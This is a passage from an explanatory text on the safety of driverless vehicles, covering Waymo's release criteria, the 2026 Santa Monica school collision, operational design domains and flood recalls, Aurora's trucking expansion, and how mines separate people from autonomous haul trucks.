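Koopman and Widen therefore define safety as meeting a set of constraints, with limits on total risk as only one of them. Another might be that risk must not rise for any group g:

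R(automated, g) ≤ R(human, g) for every g

This would rule out the trade between occupants and pedestrians, but someone has to choose the groups. A narrow group, such as children outside schools at drop-off time, may be in too few crashes for anyone to test the condition. Applied strictly, the condition would also rule out a vehicle that saved many lives but slightly increased the risk to firefighters. The British draft is more flexible because developers would only have to avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group.

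### Waymo's twelve release criteria

Waymo replies that it does not rely on averages alone. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) call the debate over whether to judge total harm or behaviour in individual events a "false choice", because an operator needs to assess both. They set out the twelve criteria that Waymo uses before releasing new software or expanding its service, in four groups according to what they measure.

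| What Waymo measures | Criteria | How it judges them |
|---|---|---|
| Driving performance | Collision avoidance testing; predicted collision risk; impeded progress; compliance with road rules | Mostly by numbers, such as scenario scores, collisions per million miles and rates of improper stops |
| Danger to vulnerable people and risk of severe crashes | Interactions with vulnerable road users; high-severity assessment | By numbers and expert judgement, including reviews of incidents and coverage of scenarios that could cause serious injury |
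| Hazards in the design | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | By expert ratings of risk and checks that the safety work is complete |
| Known faults and new problems | Conservative severity estimates; risk management; field safety | By expert ratings, deadlines for resolving issues and monitoring of the fleet |

Even the numerical criteria involve judgement. Waymo predicts collision risk by combining real collisions with simulations of how near misses could have turned out. It then compares the predicted rate with a human benchmark, adjusted to make the comparison fair. Analysts still have to decide how confident they are in the difference.

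The high-severity assessment deals with situations that nobody has listed. Waymo's staff check how many foreseeable high-injury scenarios their tests cover, then judge how well they have limited the unknown ones. They base this judgment partly on how often they discover new scenarios. As with Good and Turing's method, frequent discoveries suggest that many more remain.

Waymo does not publish the thresholds in this paper. The high-severity criterion has the placeholder "X%" where it needs a frequency. Favarò and colleagues say industry and regulators should first settle which measures to use, then agree on minimum benchmarks. They refer readers to other papers for how Waymo sets some of its targets. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says the industry has no consensus on how to show that a vehicle is ready.

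At Waymo, the specialist in charge of each method proposes targets and reports the results. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and recommends whether to approve the release. A Safety Board approves the targets and makes the final decision. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to loosen them after a poor result.

The Board can also approve a release with limits. It may exclude driving in dense fog, introduce the software gradually, restrict total mileage or allow more miles in one city than another. Suppose Waymo predicts one serious injury per 10 million miles, but the true rate is one per 2 million. A limit of 1 million miles would keep the expected number of serious injuries to 0.5 while staff looked for the error, although it would not reduce the risk per mile.

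Waymo weighs the twelve results together qualitatively because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet add all the different risks into one number. No criterion takes priority, and a single failing measure seldom determines the outcome, although individual events have blocked or restricted deployments.

Waymo's reply therefore answers only part of Koopman and Widen's objection. Waymo's criteria cover traffic law and vulnerable road users as well as total harm, but Waymo could let good results on some criteria outweigh a poor result on another. Under a system of constraints, failing any one of them would be enough to stop a release. Outsiders cannot tell how often Waymo makes such trade-offs without knowing its thresholds and results.

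### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation board, the NTSB, describes the crash. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned onto a side street and was travelling at 17 mph. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane and ran across the street from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her with its front right side. She reported minor injuries and did not need to be taken to hospital.

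The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone ended about 40 feet before the point of impact. A car travelling at 17 mph covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. The preliminary account does not give the car's speed inside the school zone.

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph involves more than five times the kinetic energy of one at 6 mph, so the difference matters if the figures are right, but both impact speeds come from Waymo. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that the company should release the video.

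Waymo did not name the model in its statement. Koopman compares the company's reasoning to NIEON, the driver model from its collision avoidance tests. He objects that such models measure how well a driver reacts once a danger is visible, but not whether the driver should already have slowed down. He argues that a careful driver would expect children to appear between cars at school drop-off time and would slow down or take another route. He told Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes than older ones but much worse safety records.

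A rough calculation shows how much a car's speed before braking matters. Over a given distance, steady braking reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. For Waymo's car, the reduction was at least 17² − 6², or 253. The same braking from 15 mph would have stopped the car before it reached the girl, because 15² is only 225. The modelled human would have braked later, reducing the square of the speed by 17² − 14², or 93, which would still have been enough to stop from 9 mph, since 9² is 81.

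The calculation assumes that a slower car would have braked just as hard and been the same distance from the girl when she appeared, though it would actually have been somewhere else when she ran out. But the calculation shows why comparing drivers who both start at 17 mph cannot settle whether the collision was avoidable.

Waymo could answer that 17 mph was already cautious on a street with a 25-mph limit. Koopman acknowledges that outsiders do not know whether the car had adjusted its speed to its surroundings, but he sees no reason to assume it had, since Waymo has not said so.

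In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. Investigators also plan to examine how the system should behave around schools, whether it obeys posted speed limits and what the car did after the impact.

NHTSA describes a street with several double-parked vehicles, a crossing guard and other children, while the accident investigators, who had video, describe a queue at a stop sign. Double-parked cars would have been a stronger warning that children might be getting out.

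The four standards can lead to different verdicts on the same collision:

| Standard | Question about the collision | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Does the fleet cause less harm than human drivers over comparable miles? | Acceptable if the fleet's overall record is good, since one minor injury barely changes it |
| Careful and competent driver | Would such a driver have been going more slowly before the girl appeared? | Unacceptable if Koopman is right; acceptable if 17 mph was cautious enough |
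| Absence of unreasonable risk | Does the car have a defect that creates a risk society would not accept? | Undecided while NHTSA investigates |
| Reasonably practicable | Did Waymo leave out a precaution whose cost was not grossly disproportionate? | Probably unacceptable if the car could have recognised the drop-off scene and slowed down |

The workplace duty does not govern robotaxis on Californian streets, but the delay from slowing down is easy to estimate. Driving 200 metres at 10 mph instead of 17 mph takes about 18 seconds longer. Suspending rides during school pickup and drop-off hours, as the Austin and Atlanta districts have requested, would be a greater burden on Waymo and its passengers.

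The choice of standard also affects what the operator has to do next. If Waymo relied only on positive risk balance, it could add the injury to its statistics and leave the software unchanged. To meet the careful and competent standard, it would need evidence that its cars slow down near schools before any child steps into the road.

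## Limiting where and when road vehicles drive

The school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at certain hours, regardless of how well the software drove. Operators already set similar limits. A company that cannot make a truck safe on ice can keep it in the depot when the roads freeze, but its safety case then has to show that the truck stays there.

### What the operational design domain means

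SAE defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions in which a driving automation system is specifically designed to operate. These can include the roads, speeds, weather and time of day. They can also require a road to have certain features, such as a barrier between opposing lanes, or to lack others.

The ODD is different from a service area, a map or a legal permit, though people often confuse them. A *service area* is the part of a city where passengers can book a ride. Waymo's service area in San Antonio covered 60 square miles in spring 2026, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Bad weather can put a car outside its ODD while it is still inside its service area. Waymo opened in Denver in September while it was still testing its cars in snow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses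 service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

A *map* records road features such as traffic lights, speed limits and one-way streets. A road can be on the map but outside the operational design domain (ODD). The software should not plan a route along such a road. Aurora restricts its trucks' routes by speed limit, type of road and type of traffic signal or sign.

A *legal permit* is permission from a public authority. California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, and the company then stopped using freeways in the rest of the country too, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo itself decided on the wider withdrawal, which went beyond California's legal order.

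Waymo also refers to an "approved scope of operation", the conditions in which it currently lets its software drive. The company can narrow this scope within a day without redesigning anything.

### Writing down the limits

An ODD must consist of conditions that someone can check. Loba and colleagues build theirs from statements that include or exclude named attributes, such as road types, following the international standard ISO 34503. Aurora described its limits more plainly shortly before its driverless launch in 2025, listing some conditions that applied from the start and others it expected to reach during that year.

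| Condition | Aurora's limit | Example of a hazard it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Public roads in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, between terminals outside dense urban areas | Long drives through narrow city streets |
| Speed | Roads with limits of 25 to 75 mph | Much faster traffic coming up from behind |
| Light | Day and night | None, since Aurora excludes no hours |
| Wind | Sustained wind up to 25 mph, gusts up to 35 mph | A crosswind that pushes the trailer out of its lane |
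| Rain | Light to medium | Heavy spray that hides the vehicle ahead |
| Ice | No trucks on icy roads | A skid on a frozen bridge |
| Temporary conditions | Highway work zones with cones and barriers | Work zones with no physical markers |

Excluding one condition can remove many related hazards. If its trucks never drive on ice, Aurora does not have to show how far a loaded trailer slides or how the software responds when other vehicles lose control. Aurora classifies icy roads as a known hazardous scenario (Area 2 in ISO 21448) and controls the risk by not sending trucks out in those conditions.

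The effects of exclusions also multiply. In the example of a street described by 20 features with five values each, excluding one value of every feature cuts the number of combinations from 95 trillion to about 1.1 trillion (4 to the power of 20). That removes almost 99% of them, but engineers still can't test a trillion combinations one by one.

Limits on where and when a vehicle drives also can't exclude hazards that the operator can't predict. One of Aurora's examples is a helicopter landing on the highway. No limit on roads, hours or weather would prevent that, so Aurora relies on the truck to track the helicopter as an unfamiliar object and drive around it. Limits make other hazards rarer but don't eliminate them. Pedestrians seldom walk on highways, and Aurora's trucks had never encountered one lying in the road, but the company still used test tracks to collect data on people in that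 position.

### Aurora's staged expansion

Aurora has widened its operating domain in stages. Before the driverless launch, its trucks hauled freight with a human operator on board on three routes: Dallas to Houston, Fort Worth to El Paso, and El Paso to Phoenix. Driverless runs began on the Dallas–Houston route in spring 2025. About six months later, FreightWaves reported an expansion to El Paso. Aurora had also planned to add driverless operation in bad weather during 2025, and it expected to cover night driving and light to medium rain, among other conditions, by the end of that year.

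When Aurora builds the safety case for a new domain, trained drivers collect data by driving the roads manually, and engineers simulate the scenarios they expect there. The engineers then analyse the hazards, develop any missing abilities and test the software against the domain's requirements.

A new route requires evidence about that road. For Dallas–Houston, Aurora reconstructed fatal heavy-truck crashes from 2018 to 2022. In 29 of them, its software could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and the company concluded that the software would have prevented all 29. The reconstructions are useful evidence about mistakes human drivers make on that highway, but they don't show what new mistakes the software might make. They also don't cover the road to El Paso, which has a different crash history.

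Night driving depends on detecting unlit objects early enough. Aurora says its long-range lidar, a sensor that measures distance with its own laser light, can detect objects more than 450 metres away. A truck at 65 mph takes about 15 seconds to cover that distance, which is plenty of time to stop or change lanes if the software correctly interprets what the lidar detects.

In rain, the truck must also monitor how well its sensors are working. Aurora designed its trucks to detect when rain or dirt degrades a sensor, clean the lens with air and washer fluid, and pull over if cleaning is not enough. The company therefore needs evidence that each of these steps works and that the trucks handle ordinary driving on wet roads safely.

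Testing one new condition at a time can leave combinations untested. Two routes, each driven by day or night in dry or wet weather, make eight combinations. Tests on dry nights and rainy days don't cover a rainy night, when headlights reflect off the road and spray may hide an unlit vehicle.

### Recognising the edge of the domain

The main objection to relying on an ODD is that the vehicle itself often has to detect when it reaches the limits, and it may have to do so with the same sensors whose weaknesses led engineers to set those limits. For example, a truck whose sensors work poorly in heavy rain may still need them to detect that the rain is heavy.

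Some limits are easy to enforce. Software can compare the truck's position with the map, and a dispatcher can read the wind forecast before departure. A limit such as "light to medium rain" is harder to enforce, because the company has to turn it into a number, such as millimetres per hour, and the truck has to estimate that number as it drives. Floodwater is harder still, because its depth is difficult to judge from the surface and one lane may be passable when the next is not.

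Loba and colleagues say that developers should try to keep vehicles inside the ODD but that some exits are inevitable. The three steps of their snowfall argument also apply to floods. The vehicle has to detect the deep water, classify it as outside the ODD and come to a stable stop. If each step succeeds 95% of the time when the one before it has succeeded, the whole response works about 86% of the time (0.95³).

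For the last step, Loba and colleagues suggest measuring how often a triggered manoeuvre reaches a minimal risk condition. If too many fail, the developer looks for the cause and may have to improve the manoeuvre. They also expect some warnings early in commercial service to require only a change to the assumptions or thresholds behind the measurement. This is reasonable if the threshold was wrong, but a developer may also be tempted to change it so that a bad result passes.

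Missed detections are difficult to count because a car that fails to recognise heavy snow logs the trip as ordinary. To find them, the operator needs a separate source, such as weather-station data or staff reviews of the video.

False alarms are a problem too. If a fleet encountered 100,000 patches of water, 100 of them too deep to cross, a monitor that caught 95% of the deep patches and misjudged 1% of the shallow ones would miss five dangerous patches and cause 999 unnecessary stops. On a fast road, an unnecessary stop can lead to a rear-end collision. Designers therefore have a reason to make a car slow down first and stop only when the evidence of deep water is stronger, as long as it can still stop in time.

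### The flooded roads of 2026

Waymo had been operating in San Antonio for about two months when floodwater stranded one of its cars in early April 2026. On 20 April, another empty car approached a flooded section of a 40-mph road. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and kept going, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept it into Salado Creek, Texas Public Radio reported. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

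The San Antonio area had two flash flood warnings that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. The car also detected the water, so the first step in Loba and colleagues' argument succeeded, and better detection alone would not have fixed the problem. Either the software did not treat the flood as a reason to stop, or it failed to carry out the stop. In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo gave no cause but said the car may slow without stopping after it detects floodwater on a higher-speed road. Loba and colleagues had found a similar gap in their own template, which covered detecting an ODD exit but not acting on it.

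Waymo narrowed its approved scope of operation the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving where and when faster roads were more likely to flood. On 24 April its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation automated driving systems. NHTSA noted in a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and told the company to describe it in an amended report.

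The interim limits had been in place for a month when a sudden downpour flooded parts of Atlanta on 20 May. An empty Waymo car stopped at a flooded road and became stuck in the water. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, Waymo said this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory and before the company's other triggers for weather controls could take effect.

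Rachael Knudsen, a newspaper videographer, was riding in another Waymo car that got stuck three times in Atlanta that day. She described the trip in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The car first tried to pull over for safety and ended up in a flooded church parking lot. It later entered a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the lane with more water even though cars were getting through in the other one. Her usual 20-minute commute took two and a half hours.

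Her account suggests a different failure from the one in San Antonio. A car that enters water at normal speed has probably not recognised the danger, so a rule to stop after detecting deep water would not help. The first incident also shows that a car can drive into a hazard by pulling over to avoid it.

Waymo did not answer when the Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main. No weather forecast would predict such flooding, so the car would have to rely on its sensors or on a warning from someone nearby.

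Waymo had suspended service in six US cities by 25 May, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Infobae's later report, *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), listed five: Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio.

Waymo had more notice of San Francisco's storm on 18 November. It followed the forecast for hours and reduced its fleet before suspending service shortly after 11 a.m. Even so, the mayor counted at least five cars stranded on flooded streets, Infobae reported. Some cars blocked intersections, apparently because they could not drive through the water or were avoiding it, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Stopping is safer than driving into deep water, but a stopped car can obstruct people trying to get out of the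 flooded area.

One difficulty is that a fleet needs time to leave the road. If a ride takes 20 minutes and the drive back to a depot takes another 20, a warning 10 minutes before a flood will leave many cars on the road. The following week, Waymo acted sooner, closing its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November because of forecast storms, unusually high tides and official safety advice, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

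### Repair or retreat

Semafor described Waymo's suspensions in May as "retreats". In the formula proposed by Putze and colleagues, a retreat that keeps cars away from floods lowers P(T), the probability of the trigger. Making cars stop at floods lowers P(B | T), the probability that a car behaves dangerously once it meets the trigger. Waymo's interim remedy lowered only P(T), so a car that still came across a flood on a fast road could make the same mistake as before.

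Narrowing the domain was still a sensible response. Aurora lists both restrictions on use and design changes as ways to deal with known hazards. Waymo applied its restrictions to every affected car on the day of the accident, but had not finished the software fix three weeks later.

But restrictions only help with floods the operator can anticipate. If they keep cars away from 90% of floods, and all floods are equally dangerous, they remove 90% of the flood risk. A software repair that makes cars stop at nine out of ten of the remaining floods would raise the reduction to 99%. Without the repair, the remaining risk comes from sudden floods like Atlanta's. Waymo's cars would encounter roughly twice as many of these if the company doubled its fleet, as it reportedly planned to do by the end of 2026.

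A narrow domain also reduces the operator's business. Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week in May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). If those trips were spread evenly across the 12 cities where it then operated, closing six would cancel about 36,000 a day. The real figure was probably lower because some of the closed services were new and small. When a service closes, passengers who depend on it have to find another way to travel, perhaps in a storm.

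The public also loses some of the promised safety benefit. If robotaxis are safer than human drivers but stay off the road in bad weather, people who have to travel will use human-driven cars when conditions are worst. The loss was smaller in San Francisco in late November, because officials had asked everyone to avoid nonessential travel. A city where robotaxis stopped for every heavy shower would lose more of the benefit.

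When Waymo keeps its driverless cars out of bad weather, it also gets no driverless experience in that weather. It therefore has to gather evidence with safety drivers, on test tracks or in simulation before it can widen the domain again.

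## How mines keep people and driverless trucks apart

A mine operator controls both where its driverless trucks go and who else uses the roads, whereas Waymo controls only where its cars go. The mine operator builds the roads, trains the people who drive on them and can stop all traffic at once. The safety argument for a driverless haul truck therefore relies heavily on the second premise, that the operating domain excludes what the system cannot handle. Keeping people out of the truck's way matters most, because a loaded truck can weigh several hundred tonnes.

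### How an autonomous haulage system works

An autonomous haulage system consists of the driverless trucks, the software that directs them, a wireless network and the equipment that tracks other vehicles. The Japanese equipment maker Komatsu says it brought the first commercial system to market in 2008, according to Power Progress' *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone* (2026). Details vary between makers, but a typical trip has five steps:

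1. Mine planners draw the roads, intersections, loading points and dumps on a digital map. Staff release each road in the software before trucks can use it.
2. The supervisory system, the central software that directs the fleet, assigns a truck to an excavator and gives it a route.
3. The supervisory system reserves the stretch of road ahead for that truck. Any other driverless truck that needs the same stretch has to wait.
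4. The truck works out its position from satellite signals and its own motion sensors. It also scans the road with radar or lidar, and slows or stops if it detects an obstacle.
5. The truck reverses to the loading point, takes its load from the excavator and drives to the dump.

People still work around the driverless trucks, driving excavators, graders, light vehicles and the water carts that keep down dust. Each of these vehicles carries a tracking unit that reports its position, and the supervisory system surrounds the vehicle with a "safety bubble" that driverless trucks must not enter. A display in the cab can show the driver where nearby trucks are about to go.

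The trucks drive themselves only inside an autonomous operating zone, the part of the mine reserved for them. Earth banks, gates and signs mark its edge. Drivers need training, a tracking unit and permission to enter, and anyone without these needs an escort. A truck stops if it loses its wireless connection or receives an emergency stop signal.

Controllers watch the fleet from a control room, direct individual trucks and close areas where people need to work. Before anyone walks up to a truck, a controller or field worker has to suspend it so that it can't move by itself. Lights on the truck show its mode, because a stationary truck may only be waiting for the road to clear. In an emergency, controllers isolate part or all of the zone and shut down the machines before the rescue team goes in.

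### Separation instead of perception

A robotaxi has to detect a person in the road, predict where that person will go and drive accordingly. A mine relies first on keeping people on foot out of the area where driverless trucks operate, then on the control room knowing about anyone who is on foot there, and then on the truck's own sensors.

Suppose vehicles without tracking units stray into the path of a driverless truck ten times a year, and the truck fails to stop in time once in every 20 incursions. The mine can expect a collision every two years. If better gates cut the incursions to one a year, it can expect a collision every 20 years, with no change to the truck. In the formula for estimating harm, the gates lower P(T), the probability of the trigger.

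Separation also protects people from dangers that nobody has listed. In January 2018, lightning struck an empty driverless truck as it climbed a ramp, according to *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 260* from WorkSafe WA, Western Australia's workplace safety regulator. Heat broke down the material inside a front tyre, which exploded and damaged the engine, the deck and the cab, where a driver would have sat. The mine kept everyone away until the area was safe, and nobody was hurt. The mine did not need to predict the explosion, because an empty cab and an exclusion zone protect people whatever the cause.

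The weakness of this approach is that it relies on people following the rules on every shift. People break such rules in ordinary mines too. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes supervisors who drove a light vehicle into a controlled area without following the entry procedure. They had seen one haul truck leave and assumed it was safe. A second truck, loaded and travelling at about 20 km/h, collided with their vehicle as they were driving out.

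A mine's safety case therefore needs different evidence from a robotaxi company's. Besides tests of the truck's sensors, a reviewer would want to see entry logs, training records, radio coverage tests and proof that the digital map matches the ground. The map needs constant checking because excavators move, dumps grow and planners open new roads.

### What the maker, the mine and the regulator have to show

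Waymo runs both the car and the service, but responsibility for a driverless mine truck is usually split between one company that supplies the haulage system and another that supplies the roads, the workers and often the wireless network.

The international standard for these systems is ISO 17757, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), which ISO confirmed as current in 2024. It sets safety criteria for autonomous and semi-autonomous machines and for the systems and infrastructure they depend on, including hardware and software. It also gives guidance on using them safely throughout their working lives, at the surface or underground.

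Western Australia's code of practice, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), divides the work in more detail. It uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for recommendations. Most of the duties in the table are recommendations, but the mine has to submit its plan.

| Party | What it shows or checks |
|---|---|
| System builder | How the machines perform, which standards they meet, what tests they passed and what risks remain |
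| Mine operator | That the site suits the system, its network and other equipment meet the builder's requirements, workers are competent and procedures cover the remaining risks |
| Regulator | Whether the operator's project management plan shows enough control over the risks, and whether reported incidents call for action |

Each party depends on information from another. A builder may know how far a loaded truck travels before stopping on a dry, level road, but only the mine knows how steep and wet its own roads are. If the mine uses the builder's dry-road figure to set a speed limit for a wet ramp, the truck will go too fast even if both companies' paperwork is complete.

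The code sets two standards of acceptable risk. The operation should be at least as safe as a comparable one with drivers, even when communications fail, and the mine has to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. The second standard is important because a mine that already had a poor safety record could easily meet the first.

The code also requires a mine to report a truck that fails to stop, leaves its designated area through a malfunction or starts without an all-clear. It does not require a report when a truck fails to start on command. This distinction makes sense if a stationary truck is safe, although some of the incidents below began with trucks that had stopped correctly.

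The plan's many headings include the system's limits, layers of protection, emergency response and a detailed risk assessment, and they cover much of what a safety case would contain. But a mine could fill in every heading without explaining how the documents together show that the operation is safe. Loba and colleagues saw the same weakness in the paperwork for driver-assistance features.

The Global Mining Guidelines Group, an industry group, recommends a fuller argument in its 2021 white paper, *System Safety for Autonomous Mining*. The recommended approach includes a safety case and extends the analysis to people, surroundings and the connections between machines. Mines already use functional safety, a set of methods for showing that equipment responds correctly to its inputs, but the paper describes these methods as inadequate for systems that depend on human behaviour. A tired driver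 may read the same display differently on two nights, while a brake controller should respond to the same signal in the same way each time. The paper is educational and not binding.

*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a University of Queensland white paper, criticises existing official guidelines for paying too little attention to how people and technology work together. Haight and Burgess-Limerick, in *Global Mining Automation Experience*, recommend that mines address this when they buy the equipment, using methods from other industries. A confusing screen is much harder to replace once the control room is in use, and the mine may then have to rely on training people to work around it.

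### When the map and the ground disagree

A collision with a water cart shows how separation can fail even if a truck follows its instructions. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, dates the collision to 2015. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* explains what happened.

During a night shift, a controller directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop to reach an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground or told other drivers what it was for. The driver of an oncoming water cart did not expect the truck to turn across the road, and he took evasive action too late to avoid a collision. He had minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

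The truck detected the water cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h (11 metres per second) and could not respond in time. A display in the cart could show the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. The regulator also blamed the mine's procedure for planning and assigning roads.

Better sensors might have reduced the damage, but checking the new intersection on the ground before releasing it in the software would have dealt with the problem earlier. The mine could have required a supervisor to drive the route, confirm the signs and tell the other drivers first. The display alone was a weak defence because a driver at night also has to watch the road.

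Wrong boundaries create a similar danger. If an excavator removes the edge of a bench, one of the steps in the side of a pit, while the map still shows a road there, the supervisory system may send a truck over the drop. Obstacle detection offers limited protection if the designers built it to find objects on the road rather than missing ground. The Western Australian code lists both outdated survey plans and falls to a lower level among the risks to assess.

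### Stopped trucks that start again

A truck that loses its connection stops, which is usually the right response, but it may be dangerous for people to approach it afterwards. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a near miss that began when a trailer supplying wireless coverage failed.

When two driverless trucks stopped, a mine sent two operators to recover them manually. Staff believed the trucks had lost their connection and could not drive off, but both were still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost communications, and the safety bubble around those vehicles kept the trucks from moving.

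Staff then gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area. When someone deactivated the last vehicle that had lost communications, its safety bubble disappeared. The trucks resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and moved forward just as the operators were about to board. One operator climbed into the cab and took control. The other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

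The trucks were in "exception mode", a temporary halt from which they could resume, and nobody had suspended them. The operators did not check the mode lights, and the trucks did not detect the people beside them. WorkSafe WA also found that staff could override functions meant to be critical safety controls. Earlier communication faults had made stopped trucks a familiar nuisance, which may have made the operators less wary.

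Mining Monthly's *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* describes a similar incident at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland. After communications failed, the operator of a manned excavator lowered its bucket to the ground and left the cab. The connection returned while the operator was on the way back. Mining Monthly's *Autonomous truck hits excavator at Qld mine* reported that a driverless truck reversed into the excavator before the operator could move the boom aside, damaging one of the hydraulic cylinders.

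In both cases the trucks stopped as designed, but the safety argument did not adequately cover restarting. A safety case needs a separate claim that a truck will not move again until someone has confirmed that the people nearby are clear of it. The supervisory system can't confirm this by itself if it tracks only vehicles and the workers have left theirs.

Requiring a human check before every restart would close much of this gap, but if 50 trucks each lost their connection twice a shift, controllers would have to clear 100 restarts and might begin to approve them without looking. A mine with poor radio coverage would do better to repair the network first, so that restarts are rare enough for controllers to check each one carefully.

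The Western Australian code had already listed the risks of communication failures, visits to failed machines, remote restarts by someone who can't see the surroundings, and roads that exist in the control system but not on the ground. These hazards were known, unlike those in Area 3 of ISO 21448. Listing them was not enough to prevent them, because each mine still had to develop controls that worked on a busy shift.

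### Slippery roads and lost connections

Two driverless trucks collided at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia at about 11 p.m. on 16 March 2019. Mining Magazine's *Autonomous trucks collide at Jimblebar* attributed the collision to road conditions rather than a fault in the control system. *When Robots Collide* (2025), an article on the industry website OpenAutonomy, adds that the trucks lost traction on a wet road, with the loaded truck travelling at 27 km/h and the empty one at 14 km/h.

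Water on a slope can increase stopping distance sharply. If v is a truck's speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, μ is the grip between tyre and road and s is the gradient, the distance d it needs to stop while going downhill is roughly:

d = v² / (2g(μ − s))

Suppose a truck is travelling down a 10% ramp at 27 km/h. With a grip of 0.3, it stops in about 14 metres. If rain halves the grip to 0.15, it needs about 57 metres, four times as far. If the grip falls to 0.1, braking only cancels the pull of the slope, and the truck continues at the same speed.

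An emergency stop signal doesn't help a truck that is already sliding, so the mine has to act earlier by maintaining the road surface, reducing speeds in the rain and stopping work before the ramps become too slippery. It also has to take care with water carts, because the water that keeps down dust can make a dry road slippery. Reserving the road ahead is useful only if the reserved stretch is longer than the distance the truck needs to stop in those conditions.

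On 11 February, a month before the Jimblebar collision, one of Fortescue's driverless trucks hit a parked truck at low speed. The company told reporters that the autonomous system had not failed and that nobody had been at risk, according to The Asian Age. OpenAutonomy, a trade website, attributes the collision to a lost Wi-Fi connection. That explanation is uncertain because it was written years later and a truck that loses its connection should normally stop.

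Fortescue's statement could be correct even if the operation was unsafe, because its meaning depends on what the company includes in the "autonomous system". If the term covers only the truck and its software, it excludes bad roads and failed radio links. A safety case for the mine has to include the road and the network, because a truck can hit something when either one fails.

### Finding the hazards that come from people

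Mines usually look for hazards by bringing experienced staff together and asking what could go wrong. Hassall and colleagues, who include researchers at the University of Queensland, compared this method with three others. They applied all four to driverless haulage at the surface, automated coal cutting underground and a remotely operated coal plant. The water cart collision shows how the four methods differ:

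| Method | What it examines | A question it might have raised |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification (HAZID) | Unwanted events, their causes and their consequences | Could a truck hit a manned vehicle at an intersection? |
| Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) | Ways in which each part can fail | What happens if the display in the water cart stops working? |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Commands that are unsafe in some circumstances | What if someone releases a road before marking it on the ground? |
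| Strategies analysis for enhancing resilience (SAfER) | Ways in which people may decide what to do | Will the driver assume that the truck will go straight on as usual? |

FMECA might have missed the real cause because no part had to break. The newer methods, STPA and SAfER, directly cover commands and human decisions.

Hassall and colleagues held a one-day workshop for each case, with eight or nine people from the industry. Participants found HAZID easy to use and the most useful for identifying threats. They rated SAfER highest overall, especially for judging how serious the effects would be and suggesting what to do about them. No single method was effective across all three cases, so the researchers suggest combining parts of several.

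The comparison is useful but doesn't show which method prevents the most accidents. The ratings came from small groups working on hypothetical sites. The participants tried the methods in the same order each day, from HAZID in the morning to STPA in mid-afternoon. By the last session they were probably tired and had already discussed the most obvious hazards, which may have put STPA at a disadvantage.

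### How many trucks there are and how many people they hurt

The number of driverless trucks has grown quickly, mainly in China. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 at surface mines in July 2026, including 3,843 in China. The total includes both trucks already running without drivers and trucks ready to do so. A year earlier, GlobalData had counted 2,090 in China and 1,024 in Australia, according to Mining Technology.

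Other counts differ widely. LINE Today reported that an official of the China National Coal Association put the number of autonomous vehicles in China's open-pit coal mines alone at more than 4,000 in 2025. The official may have included other types of vehicle or counted later in the year.

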